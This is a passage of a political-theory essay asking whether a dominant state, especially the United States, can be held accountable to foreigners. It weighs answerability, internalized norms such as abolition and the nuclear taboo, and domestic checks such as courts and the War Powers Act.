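The American public did not punish its leaders for being unpopular abroad either. About seven in ten Americans supported the Iraq war when it began. Some took offence at foreign critics instead, and House of Representatives cafeterias renamed French fries "freedom fries".

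Under the earlier condition, deterrence required *pS* to exceed *G*. By March 2003 *p* was close to one, because Washington knew that France and Germany would refuse their approval. But *S*, the cost of that refusal, looked small because officials expected a short war costing perhaps $50 to $60 billion. It turned out to be larger. In the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorized, allies paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost, while in 2003 the United States paid for most of the war itself. Deterrence depends on the penalty leaders expect, and these leaders badly underestimated what they would be paying for alone.

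The case shows that three major powers, acting together and in public, could not impose a penalty large enough to stop something the Bush administration badly wanted to do. But a single war cannot show that disapproval never works. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had made the administration unusually willing to fight, and if foreign criticism ever persuades a government to drop a plan early on, there may be little public record of it.

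### Whether answering is enough

Powell gave the Council an account of his government's reasons and evidence, and other ministers replied to him in public. Some theorists would call that a form of accountability even though no penalty followed.

The political scientist Andreas Schedler divides accountability into answerability, the duty to inform and explain, and enforcement, the punishment of misconduct. Fernandez Torne (2015), in *Truth Commissions and the Accountability Relationships They Generate*, explains that for Schedler either one can be enough for accountability. The truth commissions of Chile and South Africa had no power to imprison anyone, but they made officials' crimes public. Elections can provide enforcement without answerability, since voters may remove a government without listening to its explanations.

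In *Delimiting Democratic Accountability*, Philp (2009) also puts explanation at the centre, defining officials as accountable if somebody can require them to explain and justify their actions. He warns that theorists often distort the concept to fit their models, and that some ways of combining democracy and accountability can seriously harm politics.

In *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation*, Jane Mansbridge (2008) questions the assumption that representatives behave well only because they fear punishment. She contrasts it with a model in which people choose a representative who already shares their aims and is motivated to pursue them. She argues that selection works better than sanctions when representatives are hard to monitor and have to respond flexibly to unpredictable events. Accountability then consists mostly of explanation and discussion. A patient who has chosen a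 good doctor, for example, wants to hear why the doctor recommends an operation, and would gain little by threatening her.

This describes many relationships well, but not the one between a dominant state and outsiders. The patient chose the doctor and can find another, whereas Nicaraguans did not choose Ronald Reagan and could not replace him with someone who shared their aims. A government may happen to share the aims of the foreigners it affects, but only by luck, because other people chose it.

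Schedler's and Philp's accounts fit the case better because they don't assume that the two sides want the same thing. But the accounts run into difficulty when the powerful state declines to answer. The United States declined when the court wrote to it about reparation, and Nicaragua had no way to get the explanation it had a right to.

Supporters of answerability often assume that someone can compel an answer. In Philp's account, an official must explain because somebody can require it. Fernandez Torne says that pressure from citizens amounts to accountability only when the state is compelled to respond, and that a truth commission's powers determine how far officials must explain themselves to it. Chile's commission was set up by a new president, Patricio Aylwin, one month after he took office in 1990. General Augusto Pinochet's government would have been very unlikely to appoint a commission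 to investigate itself.

Lindberg, in *Accountability*, takes a middle position by attaching the sanction to a failure to explain. A parliament that dislikes a minister's policy might have no right to punish him for it, but it must be able to punish him for refusing to turn up and defend it. This requires much less power of the account-holder than Grant and Keohane do. A weak state may be unable to punish a strong one for an invasion but still be able to make its silence uncomfortable. If the strong state can stay silent without consequence, however, there is no accountability on Lindberg's view either.

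Bovens reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He notes that some scholars think reporting and debate are enough, but he sides with those who require the possibility of a sanction, because it separates being held to account from merely providing information. However, he requires only that the power-holder "may face consequences", which can be as informal as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. By that measure, Powell faced consequences for the case he made to the Security Council. The weapons did not exist, and he later called the speech a blot on his record. But the most direct damage was to his reputation, and he had left office by then. If consequences this mild are enough, a weak state can no longer tell from the word "accountable" whether it has any protection.

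Voluntary explanations still have some value. Because the American government had said publicly what it expected to find in Iraq, everyone could see that it had been wrong. An explanation also gives critics a standard to use later, and can help voters or courts that have some power. But governments explain themselves partly because they want something from the audience. In 2003 the United States sent its secretary of state to the Security Council with photographs partly because it wanted votes there. A state that wanted nothing from anyone would have much less reason to explain itself.

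### Obligation without a threat

A state that nobody can punish can still have obligations, though the English jurist John Austin came close to denying this. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he defined law as the command of a sovereign backed by a threat, and a duty as being liable to suffer harm for disobeying. Since states have no sovereign above them, he did not regard international law as law in the proper sense. He called it a kind of morality, which states obeyed for fear of provoking general hostility. By his definition of duty, a state with nothing to fear from other states' hostility would have no duties to them.

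H. L. A. Hart criticized Austin's theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a gunman orders a bank clerk to hand over the money, we might say that the clerk was obliged to obey, but not that he had an obligation to. Austin's theory makes this difference hard to explain, because the gunman's threat looks much like the sovereign's. Conversely, a man called up for military service still has an obligation to serve even if he has bribed the police or fled the country and has no chance of being caught. This would make no sense if an obligation were only a likelihood of punishment.

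Hart thought that obligations come from rules that people treat as standards for their own and others' conduct. People use these rules to justify demands and to criticize those who break them, and they punish a breach because the obligation already existed. He applied this to international law, where states make claims under rules and treat a breach as a reason for compensation or reprisals, even though there is no world police force. So the United States had an obligation to pay Nicaragua, and its power to refuse did not cancel that obligation. Its rejection of the court's jurisdiction did not settle the matter either, because one member of a group can't abolish a rule by ignoring it.

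Hart's argument refutes the view that might removes obligation, but he still thought enforcement mattered. He wrote that people regard a rule as imposing an obligation when there is serious social pressure to follow it. He also thought organized punishment works inside a country partly because people are roughly equal in strength, so those who cooperate can usually overpower someone who does not. States are much less equal, which Hart saw as one reason why international law had not become a system of organized coercion.

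Outsiders wronged by a dominant state often have a valid claim that they cannot enforce. The claim is still worth something if the state's leaders have a conscience or if the balance of power changes. Their position is like that of a creditor in English law who waits too long and loses the right to sue for a debt that still exists. The debtor still ought to pay, and if he does, he can't demand the money back as if he had paid it by mistake.

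### The kindly master

Republican political theorists think that outsiders lack freedom even when a dominant state treats them well. Their standard example is a slave with a kindly master, who never beats him and lets him do mostly as he likes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time and nothing would stop him. Republicans call this condition domination, and it doesn't depend on how the master behaves.

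Philip Pettit extends the idea to relations between states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). He argues that other states, companies and international bodies should not dominate peoples whose governments represent them, and that these peoples should help less fortunate ones reach the same position. A powerful state can control a weaker one without interfering. Suppose a small country wants to buy a telephone network from a firm that its powerful neighbour distrusts. The neighbour hasn't threatened anything, but the small country's ministers call the neighbour's embassy before deciding, and if the ambassador sounds annoyed, they buy from another firm.

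Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) gives a more exact account. People suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a relationship, the other side has more power over them, and effective rules known to everyone concerned do not constrain how it uses that power. The small country could therefore gain freedom by finding other trading partners, which would make it less dependent, or by joining with other countries to reduce the imbalance. If it can do neither, it needs effective rules that constrain the neighbour.

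That last requirement leads back to Grant and Keohane's problem. A rule can end domination only if the dominant state can't suspend it at will, and such a rule needs somebody to uphold it. Pettit looks to international bodies in which governments argue from considerations they can all accept, and to weaker states acting together. Both may help against a state that still needs others. Republican theory explains very well what outsiders would lack when facing a state that doesn't need them, but it gives them no means of getting it.

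### A claim or a favour

The American response to an air strike in Afghanistan shows how far a state can go in treating people well without giving outsiders any power over it. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing at least 42 people. The United States said the crew had mistaken the hospital for another building. President Barack Obama apologized, and the military investigated, published a redacted report and disciplined 16 people. It also offered $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured.

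This was much more than Nicaragua received. The United States explained what had happened, admitted it was wrong, penalized some of those responsible and paid the families. But the families couldn't require any of this. The payments were expressions of condolence, and the government set the amounts. The charity wanted an independent international commission to investigate, but that required American consent, which the government did not give. If the next government had chosen to say and pay nothing, the families would have had no obvious way to object.

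Suppose the law had allowed the families to sue, and the courts could have ordered the government to pay even if the president disagreed. The families might have received the same $6,000, but they would have had a claim they could press, and the government would have had to take such claims into account before the next attack.

This gives a standard for judging the replies based on norms, domestic institutions and long-run self-interest. Each may explain why a dominant state would treat outsiders well. To show that the state is accountable to them, a reply must also show that someone the state harms can start a process that the current government cannot stop at will, and that the state would suffer some loss if it refused to answer or comply. The person need not be powerful, because a court inside the state could supply the power, provided that foreigners can use it and the government obeys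 it. The standard is demanding, but a dominant state does not fail it by definition.

Some philosophers would say this standard emphasizes the wrong thing. Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could subjugate a whole village but prefers to live alone and is extremely unlikely to trouble anyone. Kramer thinks the villagers' freedom depends on how likely the giant is to interfere with them, so his strength alone doesn't make them less free. On this view, if a dominant state were as reliably gentle as the giant, outsiders would have no serious grievance about its power.

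Thomas Simpson raises a related objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Any large enough group of citizens could unite to oppress the rest, and no constitution can remove that possibility, because constitutions depend on people to uphold them. If unchecked power is domination even when nobody wants to use it, then everyone is dominated everywhere, because everyone ultimately relies on other people's restraint.

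This argument has considerable merit. The parents of a child in Kunduz would presumably rather have had a careful air force than a strong right to sue. Penalties can also make power-holders timid. Grant and Keohane point out that years of criticism for building large dams may lead the World Bank to avoid building any more, including some that would help poor people. A state that feared punishment for every mistake abroad might decide not to intervene in a massacre.

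But Kramer's giant is harmless only because his character is so steady, whereas governments change, as Waltz warned. Suppose each new government of a dominant state has a 90 percent chance of treating outsiders decently, independently of the ones before it. The chance that ten in a row will do so is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. A small country planning a port or an alliance that must last forty years cannot rely much on the current president's decency. Even somebody who cares only about good treatment has reason to want a claim to it that outlasts the current government.

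Simpson is right that no such claim can be perfectly secure, since judges and officials can abandon the law too. But the number of people who would have to abandon it still matters. A promise that one leader can break alone is worth less than a right that he could remove only with the help of judges, legislators and soldiers, some of whom might refuse.

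## The reply from internalized norms

A state with nothing to fear may still leave outsiders alone because its leaders think that harming them is wrong, or because the idea never occurs to them. In the earlier condition for deterrence, a penalty restrains a state only if *pS* exceeds *G*, the gain from the act. Let *m* be the amount that the people deciding would give up to avoid breaking a norm. They hold back if

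*m* + *pS* > *G*.

When nobody can penalize the state, *pS* is zero and the state's restraint depends only on *m*. Suppose a cabinet could seize the $10 billion gas field without any risk, but would rather lose $15 billion than steal it. It leaves the field alone, but takes it if gas prices triple and the field becomes worth $30 billion. A fully internalized norm would hold even then, because the ministers would never work out what the field was worth. For example, Athens sold the women and children of Melos into slavery, but no finance ministry today would calculate what such a sale might raise.

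### How norms take hold

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how a norm might become internalized. First, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859, and his campaign to protect wounded soldiers led to the first Geneva Convention. Once about a third of states have accepted a norm, others tend to follow quickly, in what the paper calls a cascade. Twenty states gave women the vote in the 82 years to 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years, even where nobody at home was pressing for it. The norm is internalized when people eventually stop arguing about it and take it for granted.

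The motives for following a norm change as it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink think governments join a cascade because they want to seem legitimate, fit in and be well thought of. This looks much like reputational accountability, which did not stop the Iraq war. The United States stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines even though more than 120 countries signed it. Only internalization would restrain a state that doesn't care what others think. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute internalization partly to habit and partly to professional training, since lawyers, doctors and soldiers learn certain values early and bring them into government.

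Koh (1999), in *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, distinguishes complying with a norm from obeying one that has been internalized. A driver who slows down on seeing a police car is complying, while one who keeps to the limit on an empty road is obeying. Koh argues that states come to obey when someone takes a dispute to a court, legislature or other body that can interpret the rule, and the government then writes that interpretation into its statutes, precedents or standing instructions. Government lawyers check new plans against these, and eventually breaking the rule becomes more trouble than following it.

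Koh gives an example from 1992, when the United States was sending Haitian refugees straight home if it caught them on the high seas but giving hearings to those who reached American waters. It had extended those waters from three miles to twelve in 1988. In November 1992 the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida and began planning to return the people on it. Then a Justice Department official learned of a 1988 opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, and the Coast Guard brought the boat ashore, though no foreign power had forced it to.

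Legal routine had protected people two miles short of the high seas, but it did not protect Haitians stopped further out. The United States had promised in a treaty not to return refugees to their persecutors, and Congress had passed a law to carry out that promise. Koh and his students sued to enforce the law, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that it didn't apply on the high seas.

### Legitimacy and hypocrisy

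Even a state that hasn't internalized a norm may have a reason to respect it. Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that a sole great power can't use its power effectively unless others accept it as legitimate, and only they can grant that legitimacy. States commonly seek this acceptance by working through laws and institutions, which then become hard for them to control. A great power's professed principles also expose it to charges of hypocrisy. If a government that preaches democracy backs a dictator, other countries can quote its speeches back at it, and if this happens too often, they stop accepting its authority.

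Finnemore adds that judicious hypocrisy can be useful because it lets a government reconcile its ideals with its interests. This works only if the government gets away with the hypocrisy. In *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, which he introduced as joint work with Finnemore, Farrell (2013) argued that the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden hurt Washington mainly by documenting what it was already doing.

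The reply explains well why ruling by force alone is difficult. An occupying army needs fewer soldiers if people think it has a right to be there. But the argument still relies on leverage, since legitimacy is valuable to a state largely because the state needs other people's cooperation.

The charge of hypocrisy also has no force against a government that stops professing the principle. In its first term, the Trump administration called on Russia to leave Crimea in the name of "a bedrock international principle", according to Just Security's *The Resilience of International Law in the Face of Empire*. In January 2026 the United States seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Chatham House's *President Trump may disregard international law* (2026) found no ready legal justification for this or for the boat strikes, and noted that Trump appealed to American interests and denied that international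 law was relevant. Critics could call these actions illegal, but hardly hypocritical. Finnemore and Sikkink treat excuses as evidence that a norm exists, because people don't explain why they are breaking a rule they don't recognize. By that test, it is a worse sign for the norm when a government stops giving excuses than when it gives bad ones.

### Britain and the slave trade

The best evidence that a norm can lead a dominant state to act against its own interests comes from the nineteenth century. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies used slave labour to grow more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, when the Royal Navy had no equal and no other country could have forced Britain to do so. Britain then spent sixty years using treaties, bribes and naval patrols to try to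 stop other countries' slave trades, until Cuba banned slave imports in 1867.

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died, mostly from disease off West Africa, and that the campaign cost an average of 1.8 percent of national income a year. By comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of development aid, gave 1 percent between 1975 and 1996.

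The navy, the courts and the diplomacy account for only 0.05 of the 1.8 percent. Most of the rest is business that Britain lost, including the slave trade itself and exports to its West Indian colonies, so the total depends on guesses about what Britain would otherwise have earned. But the losses were real. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while competitors who kept importing slaves more than tripled theirs.

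French and American critics suspected that Britain really wanted control of the seas. Kaufmann and Pape reply that its new naval bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from any valuable shipping route. Britain might also have wanted to deny its competitors the slave labour it had given up. That would have suited the West Indian planters, but they had lost their political influence by the late 1830s, when Britain began pressing hardest. Most other Britons stood to pay more for sugar. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery in the sugar islands was already in decline and that abolition served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape say historians have since discredited this view.

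Britons also knew that abolition would be costly. The 769 Sheffield cutlers who petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 expected to lose African customers. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners, when the national debt was more than twice the country's annual income.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's campaign against slavery to the beliefs of a religious minority more than to general enlightenment. Most Britons had long thought slavery wrong without doing anything about it. The campaign's core support came from Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the Church of England. Many of them believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. They also thought that the planters belonged to the same corrupt establishment that kept Dissenters out of universities and public office at home. They knew little about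 Africans and had little respect for African cultures.

Dissenters also had votes, making up about 21 percent of the electorate after the electoral reform of 1832. The gap between the two main parties in the elections from 1835 to 1857 was between 4 and 16 percentage points, so neither party could safely ignore them. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to stop favouring British colonial sugar, which would have let in more sugar grown by slaves. Thirty-three of its own members of parliament deserted, and the government fell. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of bargain a "saintly logroll", in which politicians who don't share a minority's moral cause accept its cost to gain or keep power.

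Gwee and Tan give more weight to conviction. They examined the votes in Parliament on ending the patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The two explanations are compatible, because Dissenters could elect people who already agreed with them, as in Mansbridge's selection model.

The British case is a serious problem for the view that only opposing power can change what a dominant state does. It is less reassuring for people outside such a state. A minority in Britain held the norm strongly, and many politicians went along because that minority could vote them out, so their support depended largely on a domestic penalty. The enslaved had no vote and no way to make Britain continue.

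Britain's treatment of other countries also varied with their strength. It began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ones in 1845, and in 1850 it burned slave ships in Brazilian harbours. Britain backed down when the United States objected, in 1841 and again in 1858, to British warships stopping vessels under the American flag.

### The nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because the United States held back even when its opponents had no nuclear weapons, as in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about moral inhibitions on using the bomb and wanted to break down what he called a false distinction between atomic and other weapons. Dulles hadn't internalized the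 norm, but he had to take account of people who had. By 1991, Tannenwald argues, officials barely considered nuclear use at all.

The record is hard to interpret. North Korea and North Vietnam had a nuclear-armed ally in the Soviet Union, and the American army could defeat Iraq without nuclear weapons. If *G* was small, even a weak norm would have been enough to prevent a nuclear strike.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to measure *m* directly in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They gave a sample of Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. A nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of destroying the laboratory, and a conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on which version of the story a person read. When the two options were equally effective, about 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike. When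 the nuclear strike was twice as effective, about half did. A true taboo should have been much less sensitive to military advantage. Many opponents of nuclear use also worried mainly about setting a precedent that other countries might follow, which is closer to prudence than to moral revulsion.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino made the choice much starker. Their respondents read that Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and that the resulting invasion had stalled. The president could push on to Tehran, at an expected cost of 20,000 American soldiers' lives, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad. Fifty-six percent preferred to drop a nuclear bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 percent did if it would kill two million. A third group could choose a conventional air raid that would also kill 100,000 civilians, and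 67 percent preferred that to the ground war. This suggests that people had some aversion to nuclear weapons as such, but it lowered support for the bombing by only about eleven percentage points.

Later work partly supports these results. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found in 2022 that people in Britain, France and Israel were also willing to set the taboo aside when nuclear weapons worked better. But when Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran a version of the Iranian scenario in 2020, support for the strike fell among people prompted to consider the laws of war. A norm that people consider only when reminded of it is weak, though governments employ lawyers to give such reminders.

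Surveys of the public can't show what officials would do. Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and experts playing them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But players in a game know that nobody will die, and they may have feared escalation more than wrongdoing. If the taboo against using nuclear weapons does survive mainly among officials, it depends on who holds office, and the surveys suggest that a president who ignored it might not lose much support among voters.

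### Whose norms, and for how long

Powerful states strongly influence which norms spread. Finnemore and Sikkink note that countries tend to copy states they regard as successful, and that Western norms have spread especially well. A dominant state may therefore find it easy to follow international norms because it wrote them. But some norms start with less powerful states. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote well before Britain and the United States did, and Latin American governments developed the norm against intervention to restrain the United States.

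The greater danger is that a dominant state sincerely believes in a norm that licenses harm. Racial superiority and imperialism were once norms, as Finnemore and Sikkink point out, and many people who followed these norms thought they were good. Even abolition could license harm. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes how the fight against the slave trade produced a new idea of intervention and a guiding norm for "civilisational" action. In 1861 Britain annexed Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, and gave suppressing the slave trade as a reason.

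Good norms can also weaken. Koh described how lawsuits in American courts led Congress to pass a law against torture and helped persuade the government to ratify the UN convention against it. In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel, whose earlier opinion had helped the Haitians off the Florida coast, defined torture so narrowly that the CIA could waterboard prisoners. The norm recovered when President Obama banned such methods in 2009 and Congress put limits on interrogation into law in 2015, but this came too late to protect those prisoners.

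US policy on land mines shows how easily a president can reverse a norm that only the executive has adopted. Koh thought in 1998 that the United States might be obeying the mine ban within a decade. Obama gave up using the mines outside Korea in 2014, Trump lifted that restriction in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Each change needed only a presidential decision. Even countries that had ratified the treaty could leave it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would, because they feared Russia.

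### One man's morality

In January 2026, days after the seizure of Maduro, *New York Times* reporters asked Trump whether anything limited his power in the world. He replied, "My own morality. My own mind. It's the only thing that can stop me." He also said that he didn't need international law and wasn't looking to hurt people. When they pressed him on whether his administration had to abide by international law, he said "I do" but added that "it depends what your definition of international law is", according to *‘I don’t need international law’*, The Irish Times' reprint of the report.

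Taken at his word, Trump was restrained by an internalized norm. He didn't reject international law outright, but he reserved the right to decide what it required. A republican political theorist would compare him to a kindly master, who still dominates others because his restraint depends on his own will.

A norm held by an institution differs from one held by a single person partly in how many people must abandon it. Suppose an unlawful attack needs the cooperation of five officials, each of whom has a 30 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five go along is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If the president has picked them for loyalty and each has only a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance rises to 77 percent. If he can also replace anyone who refuses, the norm only delays him. AI systems that took over the officials' work would refuse only if someone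 had trained them to follow the law.

Something like this seems to have happened in Washington. Officials' resistance blunted several of Trump's policies in his first term, but he has been overcoming it in his second, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *Trump 2.0 A Disruptive Peripeteia For International Law* (2026). In February 2025 his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the top lawyers of the army and air force, saying he didn't want them to be roadblocks. The senior lawyer at the military command responsible for the boat strikes reportedly doubted that they were legal, and more senior officials overruled him. Koh has become much gloomier. In *Concentration of Power in the Executive* (2025), he writes that government lawyers, Congress and the Supreme Court helped make Trump's conduct seem normal, and that Trump's theory of his own powers would let him ignore any restraint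 from within the executive branch.

An institutional norm also exists in a form that other people can use, whereas nobody can look up a president's conscience or appeal against it. The 1988 opinion helped the Haitians because an official could find it and show it to the Coast Guard, whatever the president felt about refugees at the time.

A leader's conscience can still be better than the institutions around him. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman told the cabinet the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he didn't like the idea of killing "all those kids". There was no taboo against nuclear weapons yet, and the army had been preparing a third bomb. Truman's order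 grew into the standing rule that only the president can authorize a nuclear strike. The rule stops generals from making the decision, but it gives nobody a veto over a president who doesn't share Truman's horror.

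## The reply from domestic institutions

A president who doesn't share Truman's horror may still have to deal with voters, a legislature, judges, reporters and officers who refuse orders. If these people can penalize the government, it matters less that no foreign power can. Immanuel Kant made an early version of this argument in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought that if a war needed the citizens' consent, they would hesitate because they would have to fight and pay for it, whereas a king could declare war and keep enjoying his banquets and hunts.

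Unlike norms, domestic institutions have means of enforcement. A court can cancel an order, and losing an election hurts a politician more than most foreign governments could. Military strength abroad doesn't protect him from either. But somebody at home has to want to impose the penalty, and people may be less willing to do so when the person harmed is a foreigner.

### How the English Crown became a better borrower

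A ruler too powerful to punish has trouble borrowing, because lenders know that nobody can make him repay. In 1672 Charles II of England stopped payments on more than £1 million of debt, owed mostly to London bankers.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) explains how the Crown's promises became credible after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when James II fled and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary. The new monarchs could not raise taxes without Parliament, so they stayed short of money and had to keep calling it. Parliament also began to audit their spending. They could no longer suspend laws, and an act of 1701 stopped future monarchs from dismissing judges at will. The Crown's opponents had beheaded one king and driven out another within forty years, which gave later monarchs a reason to respect these limits.

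The Crown could borrow far more once it could no longer default safely. The government owed about £1 million in 1688 and nearly £17 million by 1697. It paid 14 percent interest on a long-term loan in 1693 and 3 percent on one in 1739.

The arrangement worked because the people who relied on the Crown's promises could also punish it for breaking them. Merchants and landowners lent the government money, and they sat in Parliament or voted for its members. If the Crown cheated them, they could refuse to approve its next tax.

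Historians have objected mainly that 1688 changed less than North and Weingast suppose. Gregory Clark studied returns on land and similar investments between 1540 and 1800 and found no break around the Revolution. Investors seem to have thought private property safe long before then. This weakens the broad claim about property rights more than the narrower one about government debt, though interest on the debt also took decades to fall. David Stasavage found that the government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs, the party with closer ties to its creditors, held power. If he is right, how well the institutions protected lenders depended on which party controlled them.

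Hough and Grier complain in *England* that North and Weingast ignore what caused the Glorious Revolution. James had enough revenue to rule without calling Parliament for three years, and he lost his throne when William landed with a Dutch army and some of James's own officers deserted to it. The omission matters here because England's best-known domestic check began with outside help that the opponents of a dominant state's government might not get.

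### Citizens who gain from harm to outsiders

In 1698 the same Parliament ended a royal company's monopoly on the African slave trade and opened the trade to any English merchant who paid a 10 percent duty. Merchants had lobbied for this as a matter of English liberty, while the Africans they shipped to the colonies had no representation in Parliament.

Grant and Keohane identify this gap in the reply when they write that "even democratic states will act in a biased way toward noncitizens." Their examples include farm subsidies in rich countries, which were about seven times as large as all official development aid and severely harmed very poor countries. French and American farmers can vote against politicians who cut their subsidies, but cotton growers in Mali have no vote in those elections. Grant and Keohane add that relying on domestic democracy could widen the gap between rich and poor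 countries, because rich countries are generally more democratic.

Suppose a policy would cost foreigners $10 billion and earn a state's citizens $1 billion. Voters who consider only their own interests will reward the government for it, despite the foreigners' loss. If the policy instead costs the citizens $1 billion, they will punish the government because of their own loss, though the punishment will also benefit the foreigners.

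Voters can care about foreigners, but even shocking evidence may not make them want anyone punished. In March 1968 American soldiers murdered several hundred villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and some of the fleeing villagers and told his crew to shoot the Americans if they attacked. The army hid the massacre until a former soldier, Ron Ridenhour, wrote to members of Congress, and the reporter Seymour Hersh published the story. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 people and sentenced him to life in prison.

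An officer, a whistleblower, a reporter and a military court had all done their jobs. But in a Gallup poll, 79 percent of Americans disapproved of the verdict. President Nixon had Calley, the only person imprisoned for the massacre, moved to house arrest, and Calley was free by the end of 1974.

### A court that protected foreigners

Judges don't need voters' approval in the same way, so they are a better hope for outsiders. In October 2001 Bosnian police arrested Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian-born aid worker, and five other men on suspicion of plotting to bomb the American embassy in Sarajevo. A Bosnian court ordered their release in January 2002 for lack of evidence. Bosnia instead handed them to American forces, who flew them to Guantánamo Bay, a naval base the United States leases from Cuba.

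The American government chose Guantánamo for its prisoners partly because it thought foreigners held there had no access to American courts. Boumediene and others applied for habeas corpus, a procedure that makes a jailer justify a detention to a judge. The Supreme Court allowed earlier detainees' cases to go ahead in 2004 and 2006, and each time Congress passed a law to keep detainees out of court.

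In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Court ruled by five votes to four that the constitutional right to habeas corpus applied at Guantánamo, and struck down part of the second law. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that the United States had complete control of the base, even though the lease recognized Cuban sovereignty. If formal sovereignty decided the question, he wrote, the president and Congress would have "the power to switch the Constitution on or off at will". Five months later, a lower court judge appointed by President George W. Bush ordered the release of five of the six men because the case against them rested on a single unnamed source. Boumediene flew to France in May 2009.

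This meets the standard for accountability to outsiders. A foreigner started a process that the president and Congress tried and failed to stop, and the government had to release him. His release took more than seven years, but no foreign power could have compelled it.

The judges had their own reasons to act. Kennedy's argument was largely about whether the other branches could escape the courts by choosing where to hold someone, which affects Americans too. American lawyers also represented the detainees for free. Outsiders seem to do best when their case raises a question that insiders care about anyway, or when a committed minority takes it up, as Britain's Dissenters did with the slave trade.

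The protection is narrow. Kennedy told courts to consider the prisoner's status, where the government held him and the practical obstacles to a hearing. In 2010 an appeals court relied on these factors to refuse habeas corpus to men whom the United States was holding at Bagram air base in Afghanistan, including some it had captured in other countries. In 2020 the Supreme Court refused to let the parents of a Mexican teenager sue the border guard who had shot him from the American side. Habeas corpus also cannot be used after a missile strike that kills everyone on a boat, because there is no prisoner to request a hearing.

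### Congress and the war with Iran

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often started wars without asking. In 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Act, which says that a president must withdraw forces from an unauthorized conflict if both chambers direct it by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature.

In June 2026, almost four months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, both chambers of Congress directed the president to end hostilities. It was the first time they had done so under the War Powers Resolution, according to Zengerle's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (2026). The Senate vote was 50 to 48. The administration called the effort "poorly timed and meaningless" and changed nothing, according to ABC News' *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing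 criticism* (2026).

The administration had a legal argument for ignoring the vote. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't bind the executive with a measure it hasn't sent to the president to sign or veto, and many lawyers think this makes a concurrent resolution unenforceable. Congress could pass a joint resolution instead, but Trump could veto it, as he did the 2019 resolution to end American support for the Saudi war in Yemen. DeCamp's *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution* (2026) also makes this comparison. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can keep fighting with the support of 34 senators.

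Even ordinary majorities were hard to get. By late September the Senate had voted on Iran resolutions 14 times and passed one, when two Republicans were absent. DeCamp (2026) recalls in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* that Vice President JD Vance cast the deciding vote against a resolution on Venezuela earlier that year.

In the midterm elections on November 3, Republicans suffered sweeping defeats, in large part because of frustration over the war. Sixteen days later the Senate rejected another resolution to curb the president's war powers by 51 votes to 48, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*. Voters had penalized the president's party, but he could not run again himself. The old Congress was also still sitting, so the election may have more effect when the new members take their seats in January.

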